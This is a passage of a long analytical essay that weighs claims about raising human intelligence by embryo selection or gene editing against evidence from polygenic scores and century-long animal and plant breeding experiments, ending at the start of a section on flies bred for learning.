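Hsu accepts that development is full of complicated interactions. He calls biology "linear combinations of nonlinear gadgets", meaning that people share the same complicated machinery and differ mostly in small adjustments that add up. He argues that plant and animal breeding shows how far such adjustments can go. Breeders have produced maize strains whose oil content differs by 32 of the original population's standard deviations, and hens that lay almost every day instead of about once a month.

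This is good evidence against the idea that existing populations are already near the limit for every trait, but weaker evidence for Hsu's calculation. Breeders choose parents again in every generation, so if a variant stops helping, its carriers stop doing better and the breeders stop choosing them. Hsu's best genome combines all the changes at once, based on effects measured in today's population. New mutations also arise during a long experiment, so the final result doesn't come only from variants present at the start.

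Breeders also discard the plants and animals that fail, which would be unacceptable with people. *The effect of gene interactions on the long-term response to selection* (Paixao and Barton, 2016) shows that when selection is the main force, gene interactions can increase the total gain only if some variants that were harmful at first become helpful. In that case breeding could reach a genome better than Hsu's, but nobody could identify it in advance by adding up the variants' current effects.

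### From 2 SDs to 100

A gain of 2 SDs needs hardly any extrapolation, since many people are already that far above average. In the model with p = 0.1, it takes only 60 fewer unfavourable variants. At that gain, the curved lines in the table differ from the straight one by only about 0.1 SDs (1 or 2 IQ points).

On a normal curve, about eight living people would be six SDs above average, which is too few to test whether the effects of variants still add up at that level. But such a person would still carry 820 of the usual 1,000 unfavourable variants, so their genome would be fairly ordinary. Interactions between variants could easily add or take away one or two SDs, but they would have to be surprisingly strong to prevent most of the gain.

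Nobody has ever been 15 SDs above average. In the simple model with p = 0.1, reaching that level means removing 450 of the 1,000 unfavourable variants. At that frequency, the common variants counted by Karadag and colleagues could also add at most about 15 SDs. With fewer sites, unequal effects and a heritability of one half, the best genome reaches only 8 SDs. So 15 SDs is plausible, but it depends on assumptions that no one has been able to check in people. It would be enough for Hsu's more cautious claim that existing variants could produce someone as far beyond von Neumann as von Neumann was beyond an ordinary person. On Hsu's figures, that person would be 12 SDs above average.

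The case for 100 SDs fails even if all the genetic effects are additive. It assumes 10,000 sites with equal effects, no environmental variation, and unfavourable versions as common as favourable ones. Hsu's data suggest that the unfavourable versions are usually rarer. If their frequency were 0.1, reaching 100 SDs would take 90,000 sites, about eight times as many as Karadag and colleagues estimate. It would therefore probably require variants that nobody carries today, and we can't tell from the differences among living people how much those variants could add.

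## What present genetic predictors can and cannot reach

The best genome in the additive model is 8 to 100 SDs above average, depending on the assumptions. Present DNA tests make only a small part of that gain possible. They compute a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the estimated effects of many genetic variants. The most direct way to use the score is embryo selection, in which a couple having in vitro fertilisation (IVF) tests several embryos and implants the one with the highest score.

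### The gain from choosing the best embryo

Compared with an average embryo from the same couple, the highest-scoring of n embryos has an expected gain in IQ of:

gain = i × √(r² / 2) × 15

The selection intensity, i, is how many SDs above average the best of n random draws from a normal curve typically is. r² is the share of the variance in IQ that the score predicts. The formula halves r² because only half of the variance in the score occurs among children of the same parents. Multiplying by 15 converts SDs into IQ points.

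With ten embryos, i is 1.54. If the score predicts 5 per cent of the variance, the gain is 1.54 × √0.025 × 15, or about 3.7 points. Each extra embryo adds less than the one before, since i is 1.16 for five embryos and only 3.24 for a thousand. A better score helps more, because predicting four times as much variance doubles the gain.

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, tested this reasoning with simulated embryos, which they made by pairing the genomes of young Greek air force conscripts at random and shuffling each pair as reproduction would. They used a score that predicted 4.3 per cent of the variance in cognitive ability. Choosing the highest-scoring of five embryos, the usual number from one round of IVF, gave a gain of about 2.5 IQ points, and choosing from ten gave about 3.

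Karavani and colleagues also checked the formula on 28 real families with an average of nearly ten grown children each. They used height because the height score was much better, predicting about 25 per cent of the variance. They treated the siblings in each family as if they were embryos and picked the one with the highest score. On average, these children exceeded their family's mean height by about as much as the formula predicts. But the top scorer was the tallest child in only 7 of the 28 families, and was shorter than the family average in 5. An additive score can therefore predict the average gain accurately but still predict little about any one child. For IQ, Karavani and colleagues calculate that even with a score predicting 30 per cent of the variance, the top-scoring embryo of ten would have a 95 per cent range of 84 to 134.

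In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) estimated the gains from selection with much better genetic prediction. If a predictor explained half the variance in IQ, roughly all of the additive part, selecting the best of ten embryos would gain 11.5 points, and selecting the best of a thousand would gain about 24. They still expected selection alone to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over the next 50 years.

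Repeating the selection could achieve much more. A laboratory would turn stem cells from the chosen embryos into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and choose again, without waiting for anyone to grow up. Ten rounds at 11.5 points each would add 115 points, less whatever is lost as the useful variation runs out. In 2019, Karavani and colleagues thought that making eggs or sperm this way was not close to use in people. Also, without adults to test between rounds, as there are in ordinary breeding, nobody could check whether the score still predicted intelligence in later rounds.

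### The newest scores

A newer score predicts 16.4 per cent of the variance on UK Biobank's reasoning test, according to *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*. Earlier scores had not passed 10 per cent. The researchers also compared 4,642 pairs of siblings, because comparisons between siblings are a better guide to choosing between embryos. A score one SD higher went with a test result 0.406 SDs higher among unrelated people and 0.355 SDs higher between siblings.

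The study estimates the figure between siblings at 0.448, after correcting for the noise in this short test and adding 736 pairs of American siblings aged 9 and 10. The table below uses these sibling figures in place of r.

| Score | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 20 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts 5% of variance | 2.8 points | 3.7 | 4.4 | 7.7 |
| New score, between siblings | 4.4 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 12.2 |
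| New score, corrected for test noise | 5.5 | 7.3 | 8.9 | 15.4 |
| Predicts 50% of variance | 8.7 | 11.5 | 14.0 | 24.3 |

The corrected figures are the right ones for estimating the effect on ability, because noise in a test does not change how genes affect ability. Choosing among ten embryos with the best current score would therefore add about 7 points, or half an SD. That is one sixteenth of the smallest estimate of the gain possible under the additive model.

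The researchers all work for Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening. They have kept part of their method secret, so nobody outside the company can rebuild the score. Alexander's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* (2025) reports that Herasight offered about 6 points with five embryos and up to 9 with twenty, close to the corrected figures in the table. A competitor, Nucleus, offered about 1 point. Herasight accused Nucleus of inflating the accuracy of its scores, and Nucleus replied that it had validated them internally and would publish the results. Alexander discloses having used Herasight's test and says the article began with a request from the company.

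The geneticist Sasha Gusev is more sceptical. Gusev's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* starts from a sibling study which estimated that common variants account for 14 per cent of the variance in IQ within families. No score built from those variants could explain more than that, so selecting the best of ten embryos could gain at most about 6 points. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an essay on Gwern.net, had used a figure of 33 per cent and put the limit at 9 points.

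Herasight's uncorrected gain of 5.8 points is just under Gusev's limit, which is surprisingly close for a score based on limited data. Correcting for test noise raises the gain to 7.3 points, above the limit. But the limit also depends on noisy tests. If those tests were as noisy as UK Biobank's, the same correction would raise the limit to nearly 8 points, so the two results are compatible. Scores that included rare variants could also exceed the limit.

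Gusev also points out that in UK Biobank, genetic variants that raise children's IQ when inherited tend to go with lower IQ in children when only the parents carry them. The correlation between the two kinds of effect was −0.59. Gusev doubts that genes really work in opposite directions in parents and children, and suspects that the studies contain an unidentified bias. If so, the same bias could distort the scores.

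Nobody can yet settle this by testing people born after polygenic embryo screening, because the first such baby was announced in 2021 and is still far too young for an adult IQ test. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* (2026) reports that professional societies consider the method not ready for clinical use. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* (2026), which studied breast cancer scores, also advises against routinely using the screening on its own. A commentary in Live Science (2026) says that the field has no agreed standard of accuracy and that companies face few requirements to disclose the studies behind their products.

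### Why scores weaken in families and across ancestries

Researchers build most scores by comparing unrelated people, who differ in their upbringing as well as their genes. A variant that happens to be more common among families who can afford good schools will correlate with IQ even if it does nothing to the brain. A variant may also affect how parents behave, and so affect a child who never inherits it. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, by the group behind the 2019 study, explains that such variants are useless for choosing between embryos, because the embryos all have the same parents and ancestry. In Herasight's data, the drop from 0.406 to 0.355 means that the score predicts about a quarter less of the variance.

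People also tend to have children with partners who resemble them. This makes the two copies of each chromosome that a parent carries more alike, so the embryos available for selection differ less from one another.

Scores lose more accuracy when applied to people of different ancestry. Many of the variants in a score have no effect themselves but tend to be inherited with a nearby variant that has one. Which variants go together depends on a population's history, so a good marker in Europeans, who supply most of the data, may be a poor one in other populations. Among African American children, Herasight's score kept 64 per cent of its correlation with ability. If the loss is the same between siblings, the gain from choosing among ten embryos falls from 7.3 points to 4.7.

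Markers are good enough for choosing between embryos whose ancestry is similar to that of the people the predictor was built from, because an embryo inherits long stretches of chromosome that contain both the marker and the variant that affects the trait. Editing requires identifying that variant, since changing the marker alone would not change the trait.

### Editing beyond the range of selection

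*How to Make Superbabies*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, argues that editing could go much further than selection. It claims that, with data from a million genomes matched to IQ scores, 300 edits could give someone a greater genetic predisposition to genius than anyone has ever had. The post's estimate of the gain from 500 edits was initially about 50 IQ points. It rose to about 85 after the model was revised, partly to assume a better genetic predictor. Starting from an IQ of 100, that would produce an IQ of 185, which about 60 living people would be expected to have.

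Forum users then argued at length, much of the time about whether the variants cause higher intelligence or merely accompany it. One critic, a statistician, guessed that about two thirds of the measured effects are not causal. A defender of the plan cited an estimate that indirect effects account for about 18 per cent. Herasight's sibling comparison supports the defender, since the score's effect was only 13 per cent smaller within families. But siblings inherit DNA in long stretches, so comparing them can show that something in a stretch matters without showing which letter to change. Statistical methods can narrow down the candidates, though they will sometimes pick the wrong one.

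The size of the effects is also uncertain. When researchers select the variants with the largest estimated effects, some of those estimates are too high by chance. The plan's model lowers its estimates to allow for this, but the critic thought the reduction was too small. The average edit in the plan adds only 0.17 points, so a small error in each estimate would add up to a large one over 500 edits.

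Even with perfect estimates of today's genetic effects, we would still have to extrapolate, and the result would depend on how the effects combine. In the critic's example, 500 variants would raise an average person's IQ to 600 if each added one point, but to about 14,500 if each multiplied IQ by 1.01.

Edits could also overshoot. Suppose 100 variants each raise the level of some chemical in the brain, and having 15 of them gives the ideal level. The average person has 7, and nobody has more than 15. Each variant would look beneficial in a study of living people. But if ability falls off evenly on both sides of the ideal, a child with 23 would be no better off than the average person, and a child with all 100 would be far worse. A comment on *How to Make Superbabies* makes the same argument about settings that control how the brain develops or learns, where a few edits might bring each setting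 closer to its best value but hundreds would push it past that value.

An editor could reduce this risk by keeping the predicted total within the range seen in living people, but that would give up the most ambitious part of the plan.

### Evidence from very tall people

In the exchange, a defender of the plan pointed to Shawn Bradley, a former professional basketball player with no known medical condition. He is 2.29 metres tall, which is 8.6 SDs above the average for American men. Sexton, Ebbert and colleagues calculated a height score for him from 2,910 genetic variants in *Common DNA Variants Accurately Rank an Individual of Extreme Height* (2018). His score was 4.2 SDs above the average score of 1,020 other people, and higher than any of theirs.

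This is roughly what an additive model predicts. If a score correlates with height at r, someone 8.6 SDs above average in height should have a score about 8.6 × r SDs above average. Earlier research suggested that this many variants would explain 21 to 24 per cent of the variation in height, which gives an expected score of 3.9 to 4.2 SDs above average.

However, the score barely predicted other people's heights. Among 407 of them, it correlated with height at only 0.06, although a score that explains 22 per cent of the variation should correlate at nearly 0.5. Sexton and colleagues point to the small sample, but 407 people are enough to detect a correlation of 0.5. They also report that the score predicted a height for Bradley only 10 millimetres above average, and suggest that interactions between genes may help to explain the shortfall. An error of scale seems more likely, because the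 score's SD was 2.2 millimetres when it should have been about 28. At the correct scale, Bradley's variants would account for about 12 of the 52 centimetres by which he exceeds the average.

Bradley's other 40 centimetres could come from variants missing from the score, his environment, or interactions. Because the researchers chose him for his height, all of these probably made him taller. His genome shows that common variants can contribute to an extreme trait, but not that their effects add up exactly.

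*Common Variants Show Predicted Polygenic Effects on Height* examined 1,214 people from roughly the tallest and shortest 1.5 per cent of 78,000. The tallest people's genetic scores were as high as an additive model predicted, but the shortest people's scores were higher than it predicted, so something other than common variants must explain part of their shortness.

*Identification and analysis of individuals who deviate from their genetically-predicted phenotype* tested a genetic score that explained 31.6 per cent of the variance in height among 158,951 people. Only 244 of them, about one in 650, were far enough from the additive prediction to count as deviating. In a group that large, the highest score would typically be about 4.5 SDs above average. But each SD of score predicts 0.56 SDs of height, so that person's predicted height would be only 2.5 SDs above average.

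For IQ, the tested range is even narrower. Among the siblings in Herasight's UK Biobank sample, the highest scorer's predicted ability would be about 2 SDs above average. Additive prediction works reasonably well up to that point, which is enough to support the gains from choosing among ten embryos. However, a gently curved relationship is also hardest to distinguish from a straight line within that range.

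Researchers could look for a curve in the relationship between genetic scores and ability by choosing people with very high scores, rather than very high IQs, and checking whether their ability falls short of the prediction. The defenders of the editing plan said they intended to do something like this. Larger samples and more accurate scores would extend the test a little, but the highest scorer alive would still have a genome far more ordinary than one with hundreds of deliberate edits.

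## Long-term breeding experiments and gains beyond the original range

Breeders have taken some plants dozens of SDs above average for a trait, a range we can't observe in the genomes of living people. They choose parents with extreme values of the trait, breed from them, and repeat. In some experiments the average individual ended up far beyond any member of the founding stock, while in others progress stopped within about 20 generations.

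### How selection passes the founding range

Breeders' rule for predicting how much one generation of selection will change the average is known as the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

R is the response to selection, h² is the narrow-sense heritability, and S, the selection differential, is the difference between the chosen parents' mean and the population's mean. If a breeder keeps the top fifth of a population, the parents average 1.4 SDs above the population mean. With a heritability of 0.5, their offspring average 0.7 SDs above that same mean. Breeders who have measured R and S can divide R by S to get what LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection* calls the realised heritability.

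The best individual in a founding stock of 1,000 is typically about 3.2 SDs above average. If the population's average kept rising by 0.7 SDs per generation, it would pass that individual in five generations.

Selection can take a population beyond its original range because each founder carries only some of the stock's favourable variants. Suppose that 100 sites affect a trait, and that the favourable version of each has a frequency of 20 per cent. A typical founder has the favourable version at 20 sites, with an SD of 4, so the best of 1,000 founders has it at about 33. Different founders have it at different sites, and sexual reproduction combines these variants in their descendants. If selection made all 100 favourable versions universal, every individual would be 20 SDs above the founders' average.

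New mutations can add variants that no founder carried. Hill (2008), in *Estimation, effectiveness and opportunities of long term genetic improvement in animals*, describes an experiment that began with highly inbred mice, which had almost no genetic differences for selection to act on. After 50 generations, the lines bred for high and low body weight differed by about 20 per cent of the average weight. Hill estimates that mutation adds about 0.1 percentage points of heritability per generation, which is small but accumulates.

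### Robertson's limit

In 1960 the geneticist Alan Robertson worked out how far selection can move a closed population using only the variation it starts with. The limit depends on the effective population size, N, which measures how quickly a population loses variation by chance and is usually smaller than the number of breeding individuals. In a small population, many favourable variants disappear by chance before selection can spread them.

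James, in *Founder effect and response to artificial selection*, gives the chance that a favourable variant eventually becomes universal:

(1 − e^(−2Nsx)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

Here x is the variant's starting frequency, and s is the breeding advantage of having two copies rather than none. When selection on the variant is weak, the formula is approximately x + Ns·x(1 − x), so the variant's expected frequency eventually rises by Ns·x(1 − x). The first generation of selection raises it by only half of s·x(1 − x). The eventual rise is therefore 2N times the first one. Adding up all the variants gives Robertson's result:

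total gain ≈ 2N × gain in the first generation

If N is 20 and the first generation gains 0.2 SDs, the expected total gain is about 8 SDs. With an N of 200, the rule gives 80 SDs, but the population might reach the best genome its variants allow long before that. The rule can also underestimate the gain, because under James's formula, variants that start out rare and are strongly favoured can contribute up to nearly twice as much as the rule suggests.

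*Models of long term artificial selection in finite population* explains that breeding from only a few extreme parents speeds up early progress but reduces the eventual gain, because a smaller breeding group loses more genetic variants by chance.

### A century of selection in maize

The best-known test began in 1896, when C. G. Hopkins of the University of Illinois started selecting maize for the oil and protein in its kernels. *Maize selection passes the century mark* (2004) describes it as the longest continuous genetics experiment in higher plants. Hopkins created four lines from an ordinary variety called Burr's White, for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein. In each generation, the breeders analysed individual ears and planted seed from about one in five. *From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007) reports that they had completed 106 generations of selection for high oil by 2005.

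| Line | Founders (g per kg) | Later average (g per kg) | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High oil | 47 | 224 | 100 |
| Low oil | 47 | 8 | 60 |
| High protein | 109 | 269 | 99 |
| Low protein | 109 | 44 | 70 |

By generation 61, the high-oil and low-oil lines differed by 34 times the original standard deviation (SD) among ears, and both averages were outside the range of any unselected maize. According to *Limits to artificial selection for body weight in the mouse*, Falconer had suggested from experiments on mice and flies that high and low lines would typically end up 10 to 20 SDs apart after 20 or 30 generations. The figure of 34 implies an original SD of about 4.1 g per kg. On that scale, the average ear in the high-oil line was about 43 SDs above the founders' average by generation 100. Hsu uses results like this to argue that human intelligence could rise very far.

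The low lines stopped responding by about generation 76, while the high lines were still improving after 100 generations. The low-oil line had almost no oil left. Hill suggests that the low-protein line was near the minimum for a viable seed.

The high-oil line gained 2.2 g per kg per generation in the first nine generations and was still gaining 1.6 in generations 59 to 100, although its realised heritability fell much further, from 0.50 to 0.08. In the breeder's equation, the gain per generation is heritability multiplied by the amount by which the ears selected for breeding exceed the line's average. As that average rose, the ears came to differ more widely in oil content, so the best fifth, which were selected, exceeded it by a larger amount. This offset most of the fall in heritability.

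The line also gained more than Robertson's rule allows. Dudley reports an inbreeding coefficient above 0.8 by generation 70, so chance should have removed over 80 per cent of the founders' variation. That rate of loss implies 2N was no more than about 44, so the rule limits total gain to roughly 44 × 2.2, or 97 g per kg. The actual gain by generation 100 was 177 g per kg.

Dudley considers four explanations for the long response:

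- **Rare variants.** Dudley estimates that about 69 genetic factors separated the high-oil and low-oil lines, and that the high-oil versions had a frequency of only about 0.2 in Burr's White. Variants that start this rare leave a great deal of room for improvement.
- **Interactions between genes.** If effects simply added up, a cross between the high-oil and low-oil lines would fall halfway between them, but it had less oil than that. Some variants may therefore have become useful only after others had spread.
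- **The environment.** Extra nitrogen fertiliser, which the breeders introduced in generation 53, nearly doubled the rate of gain in the high-protein line.
- **New mutations.** Dudley thinks they probably helped but mattered less than the other causes. Hill gives them a larger part, because so little of the founders' variation would have survived by chance.

The breeders also tested whether the high-oil line had run out of variation. After 48 generations, they took some of its plants and began selecting for low oil instead. Oil content fell quickly, so the line must still have carried many low-oil variants.

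The extra oil partly replaced starch. Between generations 65 and 100, oil in the high-oil line rose from 161 to 224 g per kg, while starch fell from 435 to 336. Some of the drop in starch is arithmetic, since a kernel with a larger share of oil must have a smaller share of something else.

### Forecasts that failed

After 10, 28 and 50 generations of the experiment, researchers used each line's past trend to predict what it would do next. In *Predicted and Actual Responses During Long-Term Selection for Chemical Composition in Maize*, Leng (1961) compared these 12 predictions with the actual results and found that at least nine were seriously wrong.

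After 10 generations, one researcher expected all four lines to level off soon, but three of them kept changing. The low-protein line did stall for about 20 generations, but then its protein content started falling again. In the high-protein line, protein content rose for nearly 40 generations and then stopped rising for about 12. Researchers concluded that the line had reached its limit, but its protein content then rose by another 3.3 percentage points in ten generations. A plateau of 10 or 20 generations is therefore weak evidence of a permanent limit.

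The breeder's equation did little better over long periods. Leng used each line's recent heritability and spread to predict its next ten generations. Of 24 predictions, 14 were much too high, 5 were much too low and 5 were reasonably accurate. The equation is strictly valid for only one generation, because selection changes the heritability and the spread.

Most of a kernel's oil is in the germ, the part that grows into a new plant, so a kernel's oil content depends on the size of its germ and how oily the germ is. Leng's most successful method was to project the trends in these two traits separately from generation 40 and multiply the results. This gave 14.9 per cent oil for generation 60. The actual figure was 14.8 per cent, while the breeder's equation had given 17.2 per cent.

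### Chickens and mice

Chickens show how much breeding can achieve in an animal within a few decades. Researchers have kept a population of 1957 meat chickens without selecting them, which made it possible to raise them alongside commercial birds from 2001. Hill gives the weights of males at six weeks:

| | 1957 diet | 2001 diet |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 birds | 591 g | 641 g |
| 2001 birds | 2,271 g | 2,903 g |

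The modern diet made the old birds only 8 per cent heavier. On the same diet, the modern birds weighed about four times as much as the old ones.

In the Virginia chicken lines, which also date from 1957, researchers bred the birds that were heaviest at eight weeks old separately from the lightest. *Standing genetic variation as a major contributor to adaptation* (Sheng, Pettersson and colleagues, 2015) reports that the two lines differed eightfold in weight after 40 generations and sixteenfold by generation 57. The founding population averaged 797 g, with an SD of 120 g. By generation 40, the heavy line averaged 1,412 g, 1.8 times the founding average, and the light line averaged 170 g, about a fifth of it. Both lines had moved about 5 SDs, but most of the eightfold difference came from the light line because its weight had changed by a larger factor.

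Sheng and colleagues traced at least 40 per cent of the difference to variants that the founders already carried, none of which had a large effect. Pettersson, Johansson and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamics of Adaptive Alleles in Divergently Selected Body Weight Lines of Chickens*, found a region of the heavy line's genome that changed abruptly, probably because selection favoured a new mutation that appeared between generations 40 and 45 and spread to every bird in the line within 5 to 10 generations.

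The Longshanks experiment also produced a gain of about 5 SDs, by breeding mice with the longest shinbones for their body weight in two separate lines. Castro, Yancoskie and colleagues (2019) report in *An integrative genomic analysis of the Longshanks selection experiment for longer limbs* that the bones became about 13 per cent longer over 20 generations. Many variants with small effects seem to have contributed, along with a few with large ones. A gain of 5 SDs was a 77 per cent change in the heavy chickens, because chickens' weights vary much more than the mice's shinbones.

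### Faster flies, or keener ones

Weber (1996), in *Large Genetic Change at Small Fitness Cost in Large Populations*, bred from the 4.5 per cent of fruit flies that did best at flying upwind in a wind tunnel. Over 100 generations, the flies' average apparent speed rose from about 2 to 170 centimetres per second, though much of that increase may not have been a gain in ability. The populations were large, with effective sizes of 500 to 1,000, and the selected flies competed about as well as unselected ones in tests of general fitness.

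*Aerial performance of Drosophila melanogaster from populations selected for upwind flight ability* (Marden, Wolf and Weber, 1997) reports on individual flies tracked in still air after 160 generations of selection. The top speed was about 85 centimetres per second in both the selected and the unselected lines, but the selected flies reached it much more often. Selection seemed to have changed how hard the flies tried and how directly they flew. However, the flies were tracked without the bright light that had drawn them up the tunnel, so they may not have flown their fastest.

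Walker, Simons and Weber used a harder test in *Selection for increased flight performance in Drosophila melanogaster* and did find a difference in ability. In short bursts, the selected flies could fly against winds 37 to 40 per cent stronger than the unselected flies could. They were also 32 per cent heavier.

Even that comparison may overstate the gain from selection. The unselected flies had spent about 20 years in laboratory containers where they hardly needed to fly, and Wheeler (2013), in *Flying Speed in Drosophila melanogaster Selected for Fast Flight*, found that they had become slower than flies recently caught in the wild. After about 520 generations, the selected flies were still faster than the wild ones, but Wheeler thinks this was probably because they weighed more. Apparent speed had risen about 85-fold in the first 100 generations, while the difference in maximum performance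 was at most about 40 per cent.

### Where selection stalled

Researchers have also bred four lines of mice to run long distances on a wheel. These lines came to run about three times as far per day as unselected mice, but stopped improving between generations 17 and 25. Selection has continued past generation 100. Hillis, Yadgary and colleagues (2024), in *Large changes in detected selection signatures after a selection limit in mice*, found that plenty of genetic variation remained after the plateau and that the genomes kept changing even though running distance had stopped increasing.

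One possible cause was that each small line had lost different useful variants by chance. *Can a Hybrid Line Break a Selection Limit on Behavioral Evolution* (Hiramatsu, Careau and Garland, 2024) tested this by crossing two of the lines, which should have restored some of the lost variants. The first hybrids ran further than the average of their parent lines, but after nine more generations of selection, the hybrids ran no further than the parent lines. The same method had worked on mice bred for nest-building, where all four hybrid lines broke through their limits.

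A trade-off may have limited the running mice. Daily distance is speed multiplied by time spent running, and in the hybrid line, variants that increased one tended to reduce the other (a genetic correlation of −0.58). The founders showed no sign of this. Selection quickly spreads variants that improve both, so the variants that still differ between mice tend to help one and harm the other. Hiramatsu and colleagues had only one hybrid line, so this explanation is tentative. The limit doesn't seem to come from poor health, since Whitehead, Schwartz and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Breeding for Voluntary Wheel-Running Behavior in Mice*, found no reduction in the runners' lifespan or lifetime breeding success.

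In other cases, the most extreme individuals could not breed well enough to pass on their variants. Durand, Tenaillon and colleagues (2015), in *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection*, bred maize for early and late flowering. Most of the late lines stalled after seven generations because the latest plants were less fertile. One line kept flowering later until it was too late in the season to produce viable offspring. The light Virginia chickens also plateaued after about 25 generations, when reduced fitness limited further change.

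A better environment can sometimes remove a limit on gains from breeding. Groen Kennisnet's *Selection limits* describes a line of quail whose weight stopped increasing around generation 25, then began increasing again when researchers improved its diet.

### Costs that breeders can reduce

Dairy cows kept producing more milk but became less fertile. Hill reports that the average yield of American Holsteins rose from about 6,000 to 12,000 kg of milk a year over almost 50 years, and attributes about half of the increase to genetics. Fertility meanwhile fell by about 1 per cent a year. High-yielding cows lose weight after calving and may not become fertile again until they start to regain it. By 2008, breeders were giving more weight to fertility and health, which had probably slowed the gains in milk.

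Breeders of meat chickens had some success with a similar problem. Their birds' legs got worse as growth sped up, so they began selecting for healthy legs too. By 2005, 75 per cent of birds from three modern lines had good leg health, compared with 68 per cent of birds from the corresponding lines that had gone unselected since 1972. The modern birds were also more than twice as heavy at six weeks. Breeders can therefore sometimes reduce a side effect while keeping the gain, if they can measure the side effect and some genetic variants improve one trait without harming the other.

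### Are racehorses still getting faster?

The speed of Thoroughbred racehorses has long been the main example of a trait that stopped responding to selection. Winning times in the Kentucky Derby have changed little since about 1950, and as of 2008 the record still dated from 1973. Hill finds this hard to explain, because successful horses get the best mates and two centuries of mutation should have supplied new variation. A physical limit on speed is possible, but cheetahs run faster, and selection can change an animal's physiology. Hill's preferred explanation, which he admits is weak, is that the new mutations that affect speed all reduce it.

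Later research suggests that speed hasn't quite reached a plateau. In *Racehorses are getting faster*, Sharman and Wilson (2015) used a much larger set of British races, adjusted for conditions such as soft ground, and found continuing improvement, mostly in sprints. Times over six furlongs (1.2 km) fell by more than a second between 1997 and 2012, according to National Geographic. The best horses seemed to be approaching a limit over middle and long distances, but Sharman and Wilson could not tell whether this was biological or because breeders had shifted their focus to sprinters.

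Faster times could also come from better riding. A University of Exeter press release links a burst of improvement in the early 1900s to jockeys adopting a crouched position, and suggests that even shorter stirrups may have contributed to another between 1975 and the early 1990s. A later study by Sharman and Wilson separated genetic change from such influences and found strong evidence that British racehorses are still evolving to run faster, but slowly (University of Exeter, *New study led by Dr Patrick Sharman looks at genetics of racehorses*). Speed has fairly low heritability, and selection may be weaker than people assume, especially for long races, so the slow progress is not good evidence that horses are near a hard limit on speed.

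### When the comparison with intelligence holds

Whether intelligence would respond more like oil in maize or speed in horses depends partly on how much it has already been selected for. A maize seed needs some oil, but there is little reason to think that natural selection or farmers had steadily raised oil content before 1896. Variants that raised it were available but still rare. Horses' ancestors had probably benefited from running fast for millions of years, so many of the easy improvements would already have spread. Litter size in mice, which is closely tied to reproductive success, also responded slowly. Hill reports that 122 generations of selection raised it from about 10 to 20, with some help from newly introduced lines.

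Judging by the frequency of its favourable variants, intelligence looks more like a trait that selection has already raised. High-oil variants in Burr's White had a frequency of about 0.2, while Hsu's data suggest that variants favouring intelligence are usually the common ones, perhaps with frequencies around 0.9. In the additive model, with the same number of sites, the best genome is six times as far above average at a frequency of 0.2 as at 0.9. But intelligence depends on thousands of sites, while Dudley estimates about 69 factors for oil (probably an undercount). In the model, the larger number of sites would outweigh the difference in frequency.

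The number of parts of an organism that have to work together also matters. Maize can make more oil by growing a larger germ at the expense of starch, and breeders can give the plant whatever else it needs. Running a long way takes motivation, muscles, a strong heart and a steady supply of energy, and improving one may be useless or harmful unless the others improve too. Intelligence also depends on many processes, including memory, attention and learning, so it is probably more like endurance running than oil production. Experiments that select animals for learning or brain size are a closer comparison to intelligence than either.

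A trait can change greatly before it stops responding to selection. If average human intelligence rose by 5 SDs, as shinbone length did over 20 generations in the Longshanks mice, the average person would have an IQ of 175 on today's scale, a score that about one person in 3.5 million now reaches. But 20 human generations would take about 500 years.

Repeated embryo selection would avoid that wait, but ten rounds would depend entirely on a forecast made at the start, whereas the maize breeders measured ears in every generation. When Leng tested ten-generation forecasts from the breeder's equation, about one in five was accurate, and most of the others were too high.

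## Breeding animals for learning and brain size

Researchers have also bred animals for learning ability or brain size. None of these experiments has run as long as the maize experiment or changed a trait nearly as much. But they can show whether animals bred for one mental task get better at others, and which other traits get worse as a result.

### Maze-bright and maze-dull rats

In the best-known experiment, the psychologist Robert Tryon ran 142 laboratory rats through a maze with 17 blind alleys, once a day for 19 days, with food at the end. He scored each rat by how often it entered a blind alley (Tryon, 1942, *Individual Differences*). He then bred the rats with the fewest errors with each other, did the same with those that made the most, and ran their offspring through the same maze. The two lines' error scores differed little in the first generation but hardly overlapped by the seventh.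 The gap did not widen after that, even though selection continued and the rats within each line still varied considerably.

Selection seems to have separated the two ends of the founders' range without clearly extending it. The dull line ended up about as dull as the dull founders. At the other end, the test left little room for improvement, since scores ran from around 200 errors down to fewer than ten. A harder maze might have shown whether the bright line could beat the best founder.

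The gain was also fairly specific to mazes. In a similar group of 141 unselected rats, errors in this maze correlated at 0.77 with errors in a different one with 20 blind alleys. But researchers at Stanford found correlations of about zero among learning a maze, learning to work a puzzle box and learning to choose between a lit path and a dark one. Tryon concluded that rats have many learning abilities and no general one. Temperament may have played a part too, since the dull rats were more upset than the bright ones in the maze but less upset outside it.

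*Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a 2026 meta-analysis, suggests that the rats may have memorised a series of turns or followed the scent of earlier rats. When the psychologist Edward Tolman gave rats from both lines a chance to take a shortcut, about as many dull rats as bright ones took it. The scent explanation looks weak, because Tryon had already swapped sections of the maze, which would have scrambled any trail. In the same test he turned off the lights, covered the maze with a blanket and left four sections out of the route. Once the rats had got used to these changes, their error scores still correlated at 0.95 with their earlier ones.

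Another worry is that people who expect a rat to be bright may treat it differently. In a 1963 experiment, students who believed their rats were maze-bright got slightly better results from them. *Tryon's Rat Experiment*, a page on Gwern.net, argues that Tryon's maze ran automatically and the gap between the lines was far larger than the effect of expectations.

The way rats grow up can matter as much as their breeding. Cooper and Zubek (1958), in *Effects of enriched and restricted early environments on the learning ability*, used a different pair of bright and dull lines. Dull rats raised in cages full of things to explore learned as well as the bright ones, which did no better than in ordinary cages. In restricted cages, the bright rats did as badly as the dull ones, which did no worse than in ordinary cages. The genetic difference may have mattered only in ordinary cages, or the test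 may have been too easy for the best rats and too hard for the worst to show differences between the lines.

### Flies that learn faster

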